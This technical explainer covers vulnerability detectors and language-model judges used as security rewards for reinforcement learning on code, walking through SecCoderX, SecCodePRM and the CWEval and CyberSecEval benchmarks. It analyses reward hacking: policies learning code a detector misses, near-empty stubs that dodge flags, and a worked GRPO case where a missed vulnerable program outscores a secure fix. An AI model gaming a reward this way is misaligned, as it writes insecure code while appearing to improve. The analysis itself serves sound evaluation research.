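# Learned vulnerability detectors and language-model judges as security rewards for code generation

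## What is a security reward model for code?

A security reward model reads a program and returns a number for how secure the program is. The policy, which is the model that writes the code, learns from that number. The reward model may be a detector, which is a classifier trained on code labeled vulnerable or secure, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted to review code for security. Either one flags a program as vulnerable or clears it, and the verdict becomes the security reward, for instance 1 for a cleared program and 0 for a flagged one.

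Security rewards are in demand because generated code can work and still be unsafe. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 380,800 short programs from 32 language models for both function and security. Among the newest models, between 13% and 28% of each model's programs worked but failed the security test. Newer models did better than their predecessors, but no model family eliminated the gap between working code and secure code.

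### An SQL injection and its fix

Consider a Python function that looks up a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function joins the caller's text into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. With the name `alice` it works. An attacker who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. The fixed version differs in two lines:

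```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    cursor.execute(query, (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the name separately from the command and treats it as data, whatever characters it contains. Programmers call this a parameterized query.

The flaw in the first version is SQL injection. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's standard catalog of software weakness types, lists it as *CWE-89* and describes it as a failure to neutralize special elements in an SQL command. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) counts 51 instances of it in a collection of model-written code. In a case study from *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark built on whole code repositories, one model output for a blog search builds its query by joining strings and another uses placeholders. Both return the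 right posts, but only the one with placeholders is safe.

SQL injection is easy for current models to avoid. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares human and model answers to the same database task. A substantial share of the human answers build queries by joining strings, while the models almost always use parameterized queries. Models do worse on less famous weaknesses such as log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a log to forge entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues found log injection in nearly all the working programs that old and new models wrote for the relevant tasks.

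### How a reward trains the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own attempts. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that looks up a user by name. The policy answers several times, and each answer is called a rollout. A reward function scores every rollout, and an update to the policy's weights then makes high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score doesn't identify which line contains the flaw.

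A common way to turn scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

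Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that, of eight rollouts for the lookup prompt, two parameterize the query and earn 1, while six join strings and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each parameterized program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare good answer. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the case that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats, the advantages depend only on q, the share of rollouts that earned a 1. Those rollouts have an advantage of √((1−q)/q), and the rest have −√(q/(1−q)).

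When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula in *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero.

The group mean saves memory by replacing the second model that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains to predict rewards. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and added a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

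A security reward on its own would be a bad teacher, because an empty function contains no vulnerabilities. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, therefore combine two terms:

reward = (1 − λ) × share of unit tests passed + λ × security reward, with λ = 0.5

If the verdicts are right, a working lookup that builds its query by joining strings earns 0.5, and so does an empty function that fails all its unit tests. Only a program that works and resists injection earns 1.

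A judge's preferences can also train a model without online rollouts. The judge picks the better of two stored programs for a prompt, and direct preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred program relative to the rejected one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this optimization method. In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, using a static analyzer instead of a judge.

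### Four sources of a security verdict

Learned models are an alternative to two older ways of deciding whether a program is secure. A static analyzer reads code without running it and matches it against rules. An executed security test runs the program on a hostile input and checks the outcome.

| Source | Speed | Needs compilable code? | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Quick for simple patterns, slow for deep analysis | Often, for deep analysis | A fixed list of CWEs and languages | Misses insecure code that no rule describes |
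| Detector | One model call | No | The CWEs and languages in its training data | Errs on code unlike its training data |
| Judge | One model call, often with long reasoning | No | In principle, any weakness the model knows | Flags secure code as well |
| Executed security tests | Time to build and run each program | Yes, or code an interpreter can run | Only weaknesses with a written test | Misses attacks that the tests do not contain |

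For the lookup function, a static rule might search for a string that begins with `SELECT`, continues with a variable and ends up in `execute`. Such rules are brittle. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a rule for detecting unsafe web address checks in CodeQL, a leading analyzer. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and human reviewers found it in 74%.

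*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why static analyzers are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. The tools cover a limited set of CWEs and languages. Deep analyzers such as CodeQL are too slow for the thousands of rollouts in a single training step. Many of them also need code that compiles, while most training prompts ask for one function with no project around it. The second and third objections apply less to simple pattern rules. For example, the analyzer that Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues built for Meta (*Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, 2023) can process code that does not parse.

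Running tests gives the most direct evidence of whether code is secure. A test of the lookup function can pass in the attacker's string and check whether other users' rows come back. But someone has to write such a test for every training prompt, and Wu and colleagues consider even ordinary unit tests too costly for a large and varied set of prompts. Language models can write the tests, but Le and colleagues warn that the expected results may record what a program does, including its bugs, rather than what it should do.

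A learned detector or language-model judge can assess a code fragment without building it. One model can in principle handle dozens of CWEs in several languages without a separate rule for each. Training data already exists, because researchers have spent years collecting vulnerable functions and their fixes from public repositories. Wu and colleagues built their training system, SecCoderX, on those collections. The reviews can also be good. In the case study in *Secure coding for web applications* (2025), GPT-4 reviewed a login function that joined strings into SQL. It identified the flaw, explained the attack and rewrote the query with placeholders.

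Language-model judges are slower than learned vulnerability detectors if they reason at length. In tests by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 615 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an average of 6,699.

The detector's wide coverage is not guaranteed, though, and it is hard to check. Anyone can look for gaps in a static analyzer by reading its list of rules. A detector returns a verdict on every program, even one with a weakness it never learned to recognize, so finding its gaps requires testing.

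### Measuring a detector or judge

Suppose a detector examines 100 programs, half of them vulnerable:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Secure | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The detection rate is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that the detector flags, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, here 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 73%.

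The detector in the table has an F1 of 73%, only six points more than a detector that flags every program. Flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%, but the verdict is useless because it is the same for every program. The net score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 40 points for the detector in the table and zero for the one that flags everything. Zero means that the verdict carries no information about security. A detector that flagged 80% of all programs at random would also score zero.

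A second weakness of precision and F1 is that they change with the share of programs that are vulnerable. If only 10 of 100 programs are vulnerable, the detector in the table, at the same rates, flags 8 of them and 36 of the 90 secure ones. Precision drops to 18% and F1 to 30%, while the net score stays at 40 points. This share changes during training because a policy that improves writes fewer vulnerable programs.

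### Measuring the security of generated code

The policy needs a measurement of its own, and the two benchmarks that recur in this research take it in very different ways.

CyberSecEval, the benchmark of Bhatt and colleagues, uses a static analyzer with 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages. The rules first find insecure lines in open-source code. The benchmark then prompts the model either with the ten lines before the insecure one, for the model to continue, or with an instruction to write similar code. The same rules check what the model writes, and the score is the share of answers they don't flag. Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 answers per language by hand and found that the rules had a precision of 96% and a detection rate of 79%, so they miss about one insecure answer in five.

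CyberSecEval never runs the code. It checks usefulness only by measuring textual similarity to the original program, which it reports separately, and an answer that does nothing passes the security check. Bhatt and colleagues designed the benchmark's detection rules to tolerate incomplete code, but Peng and colleagues could reproduce only 562 of the 1,916 flags on its own vulnerable samples. They attribute the failures to syntax errors and missing dependencies in the snippets.

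Peng and colleagues built CWEval to judge code by what happens when it runs. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task describes a security-sensitive function without hinting that security matters, and comes with two sets of tests. The first set checks that the function does its job. The second runs it on an attack and checks the effect, such as whether the data is still intact after an attempted SQL injection, whether the program finishes in time, or whether it reads memory it should not. Each task also has a secure reference solution that passes both sets, which shows that the task can be solved safely, and an insecure one that passes only the first, which shows that the attack works.

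The main metric is Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes both the functional and the security tests. Researchers estimate it by generating n programs per task, counting the number c that pass both, and averaging c/n over the tasks. For GPT-4o, 81% of programs passed the functional tests and 50% passed both. In newer results from Santos de Moura and colleagues, 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed the functional tests and about 66% passed both.

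CWEval has only 119 tasks, so each one accounts for almost a percentage point of the score. A program that passes its security tests may also still be vulnerable to an attack they don't include.

Even so, held-out tests are the better way to evaluate a policy trained on automated verdicts. Such a policy may learn to write code that the scoring model or the rules fail to flag. This can lead to overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the reward while real security stalls or falls. A benchmark with similar blind spots would count that as progress. Xu and colleagues report that their method made models 25% to 35% more secure than an earlier method did, but static analysis supplied the training verdicts and CyberSecEval the final score, so the figure cannot exclude this kind of error. Held-out tests can exclude it because they execute the program and are not used to train the policy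 or build the reward.

The choice of benchmark has already reversed one result. SafeCoder, an earlier method that fine-tunes models on secure code, looked like a clear gain when its developers measured function and security on separate benchmarks. Peng and colleagues used CWEval to test CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from Meta, with and without SafeCoder's fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lowered the share of working programs from 31% to 15% and Func-Sec@1 from 14% to 7%. They suggest that the model had probably learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

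## How is a trained vulnerability detector used as a reward?

SecCoderX, a training system that Wu and colleagues presented in February 2026, draws on collections of known vulnerabilities to build 24,000 coding prompts from vulnerable functions and to train an 8-billion-parameter detector on labeled functions. The policy answers the prompts, and the detector's verdicts on those answers provide the security reward. Policy training uses no unit tests or static analyzer.

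Wu and colleagues object to static analyzers for their limited coverage, their slowness and their need for code that compiles. To support these objections, they compared such tools with their detector on four sets of labeled code. On comparable hardware, the analyzers were slower and had lower F1 scores. The comparison is fair for this purpose, even though code cut out of its project puts many analyzers at a disadvantage, because rollouts are fragments too.

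### Prompts that invite a particular weakness

A security reward provides no training signal about security if every program the policy generates is scored as secure. In the pilot evaluation in *SecureCodeRL* (2026), for example, the reward gives a weight of 0.6 to functional tests and 0.4 to Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. Bandit found no problems in any of the generated programs, so the security term was always 1.0.

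Wu and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for tasks in which a specific weakness is likely, starting from vulnerable functions in two datasets. PrimeVul contains C and C++ functions. R2Vul contains more than 18,000 samples in five languages, which Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) collected from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog. Each vulnerable function is labeled with its CWE but has no instruction that would lead a programmer or a model to write it.

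Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to fill that gap in two steps. Gemini was first given a vulnerable function and proposed applications that might need similar code, ten for CWEs with fewer than 1,000 vulnerable examples and five for the others. The researchers then paired each application with a randomly chosen language (C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python), and Gemini wrote a coding task likely to lead to the original weakness. Its instructions were not to hint at the weakness or ask for unsafe code. With at most 1,000 application ideas per CWE, this produced 24,000 prompts for 24 CWEs.

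One example starts with a C function that reads a default directory from a configuration file. The function has the weakness CWE-59, in which a program follows a link to a file it should not touch. Gemini proposed a build server, a deployment tool and a music production program. The resulting prompts are for a Python function that creates a folder for build results, a Java method that validates a deployment directory, and a JavaScript function that returns the valid entries in a list of plugin folders. All three keep the label CWE-59.

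The label fits some of these tasks better than others. The JavaScript function, for example, only checks which folders exist. There is no other code in the program, so we can't tell whether following a link would be dangerous, because that depends on how the folders are used afterward.

### Training the detector

Wu and colleagues built the detector by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model from Alibaba. They first had GPT-4.1 analyze each labeled function in a fixed order: summarize the code, list the CWEs that could plausibly occur in it, and check each one in detail. They then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce these analyses and their final verdicts. The 37,000 examples covered 144 CWEs and came from PrimeVul and CrossVul, which covers many programming languages.

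GPT-4.1 received the correct label with the code and an instruction not to use the label, so its analyses may be justifications of an answer it had already been given. Language models produce such justifications easily. When Weyssow and colleagues deliberately gave a model the wrong label, it produced a plausible argument for that label. They used such arguments to train their own detector to prefer valid arguments over flawed ones. SecCoderX's fine-tuning does not include this comparison.

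The next stage trained the detector itself through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The detector wrote ten analyses for each function in R2Vul. Each analysis received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the function's label and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict receives the full reward even when the argument for it is wrong. Wu and colleagues' case study includes an example, a function from the machine learning library TensorFlow with an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The untrained Qwen3-8B judged the function safe after a long and repetitive analysis. The trained detector flagged it, but on the mistaken grounds that the function writes to memory before checking the batch index. The function does check the index first, but it never checks whether the index is negative.

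Wu and colleagues also tested the detector at each stage of training. These are averages over four test sets, in percent:

| Version | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.87 | 55.65 | 57.71 |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts without analyses | 62.10 | 49.27 | 53.75 |
| Fine-tuned on analyses and verdicts | 64.25 | 62.92 | 62.61 |
| Full detector, after GRPO | 59.37 | 81.20 | 67.90 |
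| Full detector without a named CWE | 53.97 | 78.84 | 63.98 |

Fine-tuning helped only when the examples included an analysis. GRPO then raised the detection rate by 18 points and lowered precision by 5, so the detector became more likely to flag code.

Wu and colleagues say that the detector outperforms much larger commercial models, and its average F1 does beat GPT-4.1's, by 67.90 to 66.34. But it leads only on the test portions of the two datasets that also supplied its training data, R2Vul (71.80 against 64.64) and PrimeVul (61.96 against 59.90). GPT-4.1 leads on SVEN (70.94 against 68.55) and on Xu and colleagues' ProSec data (69.89 against 69.28). All these scores are close to the 67% F1 that flagging everything would earn on a balanced test set. A safer conclusion is that a small model can roughly match its teacher on this measure, cheaply enough to provide thousands of verdicts per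 training step.

### What naming the CWE leaves unscored

The detector receives each rollout along with the CWE that the prompt was meant to elicit. For a prompt built around SQL injection, it receives the code and a description of CWE-89. Wu and colleagues call this CWE conditioning and see it as a way to replace an open-ended search with a targeted check.

In their ablation, which removes one component at a time, conditioning on a named CWE adds almost four points of F1. The exact figure is doubtful because the results without a named CWE have the same precision, detection rate and F1 for SVEN and R2Vul. Such an exact match is very unlikely for test sets that differ in size and content, so one row is probably a copying error. Conditioning still helps on the other two test sets, by 2.25 points on PrimeVul and 4.40 on ProSec.

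A detector that checks for only one type of weakness can miss others in the same rollout. Suppose the policy answers the SQL prompt with a program that uses a parameterized query, which prevents SQL injection, but writes the user's name to a log without removing line breaks, which allows log injection. A detector that checks only for SQL injection (CWE-89) would classify the program as safe, and the policy would receive the full security reward.

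In practice, Wu and colleagues instruct the detector to check for any other vulnerabilities besides the one CWE they name, and the TensorFlow analysis covered three further types. The detector gives a single verdict on the whole program, so it can in principle flag the lookup function for log injection.

The detector's training gives little reason to rely on it to catch a type of weakness other than the one its instructions name. The labels record a known vulnerability, and a function labeled secure may still contain an unrelated flaw. During GRPO, the detector loses its reward if it flags such a function. In Wu and colleagues' accuracy tests, the instructions name either the labeled weakness or none, so the tests don't measure how often the detector catches one type when its instructions name another.

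Conditioning also requires prompts with a known target CWE. Ordinary programming requests don't come with one, so anyone training on them would have to guess a CWE or accept the lower accuracy of the unconditioned detector.

### The reward formula

Without unit tests, SecCoderX needs another safeguard against programs that do nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each rollout with a reference program, which is the policy's own answer to the same prompt before training. They discard prompts for which the reference has fewer than five lines. The full reward is

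reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The terms take these values:

- Format is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked code block and 0 otherwise.
- Security is 2 if the detector clears the program and 0 if it flags it.
- Length is 1 if the program is about as long as the reference. Large deviations lower it, down to −2 for a near-empty stub.
- Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference's syntax the rollout preserves.

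The similarity measure comes from *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020). A parser turns the reference program and the rollout into syntax trees, whose nodes stand for constructs such as loops, calls and assignments. The measure drops the leaves, which hold the names of variables and functions. Similarity is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the rollout. In the paper's worked example, 13 of 21 subtrees match, for a similarity of 0.62.

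The following table works out the reward for a program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 and for a stub with a similarity of 0.1, each under both verdicts:

| Rollout | Verdict | Format | Security | Length | Product term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal program | Cleared | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Normal program | Flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stub | Cleared | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 1.1 = −4.4 | −3.4 |
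| Stub | Flagged | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The length term prevents the easiest exploit, which is to delete the risky part of a task or refuse it in a line or two. An empty function easily passes the detector, but passing makes the product term negative, so it earns less reward than a stub the detector flags. Both stubs earn less than a normal program with a vulnerability.

The syntax term is a weaker safeguard. If the detector clears a harmless program of the right length that has almost nothing to do with the task (similarity 0.1), the program earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.1 = 6.2. A faithful but vulnerable program earns only 2. Similarity matters mainly among cleared programs, where it can add up to 2 points and steers the policy toward small repairs.

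Neither term checks that a program works. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the wrong variable but has 100% syntactic similarity to the correct version, because the two differ only in a name. Their complete metric therefore also tracks how values flow between variables, but SecCoderX uses only the syntax part. The reward also encourages the policy to stay close to its old answer, whether or not that answer worked. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the three policies in the experiments, passed only about 60% of the unit tests on CWEval.

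For the normal program in the table, a "secure" verdict adds 5.6 points, so a mistaken one raises a vulnerable program's reward from 2 to 7.6. With a similarity of 1, the mistake adds 6 points and the program receives 8, the highest possible reward. A correct repair usually receives slightly less because it has to change something in the reference.

Suppose the reference joins strings into an SQL query, and the policy generates ten rollouts. Eight join strings and the detector flags them, so each earns 2. One parameterizes the query, has a similarity of 0.8 and earns 7.6. The last also joins strings and differs from the reference only in its variable names, but the detector misses the vulnerability, so it earns 8. Under GRPO, the secure program gets an advantage of +1.91 and the vulnerable program that the detector missed gets +2.08. Training therefore reinforces that vulnerable program slightly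 more than the secure one, and the length and syntax terms don't prevent this.

### Results for three policies

Wu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with this reward. Training used ten rollouts per prompt and five passes through the prompts. They evaluated each model on CWEval and CyberSecEval, with one answer per task.

The main metric multiplies each program's security score by its functionality score and averages the products. On CWEval, a program that passes its security tests and three quarters of its unit tests contributes 0.75, and one that fails a security test contributes 0. This metric is more lenient than Func-Sec@1, which requires a program to pass every test.

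On CWEval, which executes the programs, the scores before and after training were (in percent):

| Policy | Secure | Functional | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.53 → 24.37 | 42.49 → 44.87 | 18.96 → 18.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.77 → 42.02 | 59.12 → 56.53 | 30.39 → 34.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.61 → 38.66 | 60.17 → 56.09 | 32.91 → 34.31 |

On CyberSecEval, static rules decide whether a program is secure, and Gemini-2.5-Flash rates its functionality from 0 to 5:

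| Policy | Secure | Functional | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.45 → 73.56 | 36.29 → 38.64 | 20.96 → 25.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.38 → 68.70 | 45.59 → 45.45 | 26.49 → 29.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.53 → 69.40 | 54.33 → 56.53 | 31.98 → 37.32 |

Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% in the combined score, which is the average of the two benchmarks. In absolute terms, the average rose by 2.0 points for CodeLlama-7B, 3.5 for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model.

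The results on executed tests are less favorable than the average. CodeLlama-7B's combined score fell from 18.96 to 18.07, although security and functionality each rose slightly. This is possible because the combined score ignores unit tests that insecure programs pass, so functionality gains in those programs don't raise it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, security rose by five points, but functionality fell by four, and the combined score rose by only 1.4.

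CWEval, with 119 tasks, is also too small to settle differences of this size. The number of secure programs rose from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama-7B, from 40 to 46 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 39 to 50 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A score near 35% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, or about 5 tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but only the 3B model's gain is large enough to be moderately convincing on its own.

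The CyberSecEval gains are larger and more consistent, at six to nine points of security for every policy. But they measure compliance with rules that Bhatt and colleagues designed to find risky coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues' own example shows why the difference matters. The prompt is for a C function that adds a slash to the end of a string. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code that reserved exactly enough memory and filled it with `strcpy` and `strcat`, which copy text without checking the available space. After training, its code measured the string once and copied exactly that many characters. Wu and colleagues explain that the older version could overflow if the string grew between the reservation and the copy. Unless another part of the program changes the string at that moment, both versions are safe. The new code follows better practice,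 but it may not have removed an exploitable vulnerability.

The functionality scores on CyberSecEval are based on ratings by a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of these ratings by hand and agreed with the vast majority. They also note that the ratings put methods in much the same order as CWEval's unit tests do.

The policies kept their general coding ability after training. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of ordinary programming problems, the share of correct first attempts rose by two to five points for every policy. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose in three cases and fell in three. Two earlier methods did worse on CWEval, where SafeCoder cut the combined score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 32.91 to 15.96 and ProSec cut it to 24.99. The comparison may be unfair to ProSec, because Wu and colleagues had to reproduce it for this model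 with data that Xu and colleagues had made for CodeLlama-7B. SecCoderX avoids the sharp drop in functionality that Peng and colleagues had found with SafeCoder.

Using a larger model raises the combined CWEval score more than this training does. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 43.50 without any security training, nine points above the trained 7B model. GPT-4.1 scored 56.09.

An independent test of SecCoderX's reward would help. Le and colleagues later compared six security rewards on the same two Qwen2.5-Coder sizes, but they did not include SecCoderX's detector.

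### Which parts of the reward mattered

To find out what each term contributed, Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B several times and left out one term each time. The scores are again in percent:

| Reward | CWEval secure | CWEval functional | CWEval combined | CyberSecEval secure | CyberSecEval combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.61 | 60.17 | 32.91 | 61.53 | 31.98 |
| Full reward | 38.66 | 56.09 | 34.31 | 69.40 | 37.32 |
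| Without security | 36.13 | 61.34 | 33.82 | 60.04 | 32.59 |
| Without length | 33.61 | 56.86 | 32.35 | 63.00 | 34.69 |
| Without syntax | 41.18 | 47.04 | 37.03 | 70.81 | 35.68 |
| Without format | 41.18 | 52.37 | 35.98 | 69.65 | 36.88 |

Removing the detector's verdict lowered security by an average of 5.95 points across the two benchmarks, nearly the full 6.46-point gain over the untrained model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the detector is the main source of the improvement.

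The conclusion holds for CyberSecEval, where security fell by more than nine points without the detector, to slightly below the untrained model's level. On CWEval, security fell by three tasks, from 46 to 43, and the combined score fell by only 0.49 points, less than one task contributes. Even a policy trained with no security signal wrote three more secure programs than the untrained model.

The effect of removing the format term gives a rough idea of how much CWEval scores vary by chance. Wu and colleagues expect the term to matter little, because these models already put their code in code blocks. Yet removing it changed the number of secure programs on CWEval by three, as many as removing the detector did. On CyberSecEval, removing it changed security by only a quarter of a point. Training with the detector clearly led the policy to break fewer static rules, but the detector's effect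 on CWEval's executed tests is no larger than the apparent noise.

The length term mattered almost as much as the detector. Removing it lowered security by 5.73 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that the term narrows the search and pushes the policy toward local repairs. The ablation gives no sign that the policy began writing stubs, the exploit the term was meant to block. Stubs should have sharply reduced functionality, but it rose by 0.82 points on average without the term.

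Removing the syntax term lowered functionality on CWEval by nine points, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the term keeps programs working. But the policy produced more secure solutions once it could restructure its code freely, and its combined score of 37.03 was the highest of any version on the executed tests.

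## How are language-model judges and step-level scorers used as rewards?

SecCoderX's detector gives one verdict on a finished program, so every line gets the same reward. If the detector flags a 40-line function for one insecure query, training makes the other 39 lines less likely too. Two systems from February 2026 try to assign the reward more precisely. SecCodePRM scores a program block by block, and SRCode uses a large language model to pick out the tokens that make a program secure. Other designs keep a single score per program but base it on a judge's rubric or on comparisons between programs.

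### Scoring a program step by step

*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer as well as the end result. A step is a block of code between blank lines. At the end of each step, the model estimates the probability that the step is secure, given the code before it. It doesn't need the rest of the program, so it can score code that the policy is still writing. The model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with an added classification layer.

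Blank lines are rough step boundaries, so for the training data Yu and colleagues drop blocks that contain only comments, join a lone `return 0;` to the block before it, and join a bare variable declaration to the block after it. In SVEN, a small dataset with human-checked labels, a function has about 14 steps. The SQL lookup function has no blank lines, so it would be a single step, and its score would be an ordinary verdict on the whole program.

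Yu and colleagues derive the step labels from security fixes. They align a vulnerable function with its fixed version and find the differences. Any step of the vulnerable function that overlaps a difference gets the label "vulnerable". The function's other steps, and all steps of the fixed version, get the label "secure". If other functions call the vulnerable code, their steps also get the label "vulnerable". Where no fixed version exists, each step takes the label of the whole function.

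This works well when a fix rewrites a bad line, as in the SQL example, but less well when the fix adds something that was missing, such as a bounds check. If the new check forms its own block, no step of the vulnerable version overlaps the difference, so the rule as written labels all of that version's steps secure.

The score of a step is a margin:

r = probability that the step is secure − probability that it is vulnerable

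It runs from −1 to 1. To judge a whole program, Yu and colleagues add up the margins with weights that favor risky steps:

R = w₁r₁ + … + w_T r_T, where wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / (exp(−r₁/τ) + … + exp(−r_T/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the riskiest steps dominate. Here is a made-up program with three steps and τ = 1:

| Step | Probability secure | Margin | Weight | Weight × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
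| Opens the database | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Reads the user's input | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Joins the input into a query | 0.20 | −0.6 | 0.68 | −0.41 |

The program's score is −0.14. A plain average would be +0.37, because the two safe steps would more than offset the dangerous one. With τ = 0.5, the score falls to −0.46.

The weighting can still fail on long programs. Suppose 100 steps have a margin of 0.9 and one has a margin of −0.6. At a temperature of τ = 1, the score is still high, at 0.84. Lowering it to −0.60 requires a much lower temperature, such as τ = 0.1.

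### How well SecCodePRM detects vulnerabilities

Yu and colleagues tested the model on complete programs and on individual steps. The baselines include LLMxCPG, which combines two fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models with a program analysis tool, and MSIVD, which combines a language model with a graph network. Results are in percent:

| Test | Metric | SecCodePRM | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
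| SVEN, whole functions | Accuracy | 72 | 60 (LLMxCPG) |
| SVEN, whole functions | F1 | 72 | 70 (LLMxCPG) |
| PrimeVul pairs, whole functions | Accuracy | 96.83 | 72.50 (LLMxCPG) |
| PreciseBugs, whole programs | F1 | 59 | 48 (MSIVD) |
| SVEN, steps | F1 | 50.17 | 25.52 (GPT-oss-120B) |
| PrimeVul, steps | F1 | 55.71 | 21.43 (Llama 4) |
| ReposVul, steps | F1 | 23.79 | 0.51 (GPT-oss-120B) |

For PrimeVul, Yu and colleagues also report the pair-correct rate, the share of pairs in which a detector flags the vulnerable function but not its fixed version. SecCodePRM reaches 93.66% with no false alarms. GPT-4 reaches 12.94%, which is lower than the 22.70% from random guessing.

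This is hard to reconcile with the result on SVEN, where the same model is wrong about 28% of functions. PrimeVul has ten times as many training pairs, which may explain part of the gap, but the model may also have learned cues specific to PrimeVul. Yu and colleagues found one such cue in BigVul and the unpaired part of PrimeVul, where vulnerable functions were often about three times as long as secure ones, so they excluded both from training.

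Step-level results matter more for a reward that is supposed to locate flaws. On PrimeVul, the F1 score drops from 97% for whole functions to 56% for steps, so the model can apparently detect that a function is vulnerable without locating the flaw. On PreciseBugs, a collection of long programs, the F1 score is higher for steps than for whole programs. It is 59% for whole programs, while for steps the paper's table gives 90% and its text gives 100%.

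### Ranking candidate programs

A step scorer can also improve code without any training. The generator proposes several continuations, the scorer compares each one's margin with the average, and the search continues from the best. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used the scores to choose among complete samples, 20 per task on CWEval. The table compares this with choosing the sample the generator considered most probable, and with QwenPRM, a process reward model without security training:

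| Generator | Ranked by | Functional | Func-Sec@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Probability | 56.81 | 32.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | QwenPRM | 57.14 | 38.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePRM | 59.66 | 42.86 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability | 67.06 | 41.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | QwenPRM | 73.11 | 47.90 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SecCodePRM | 78.15 | 54.62 |

SecCodePRM adds 10 points for the 7B generator and 13 for the 30B one. QwenPRM adds about six points for each, so a good part of the benefit comes from picking better code in general. SecCodePRM's remaining lead over QwenPRM is five tasks for the 7B generator and eight for the 30B one. With five picks per task, QwenPRM leads for the 7B generator, by 51.26 to 49.58.

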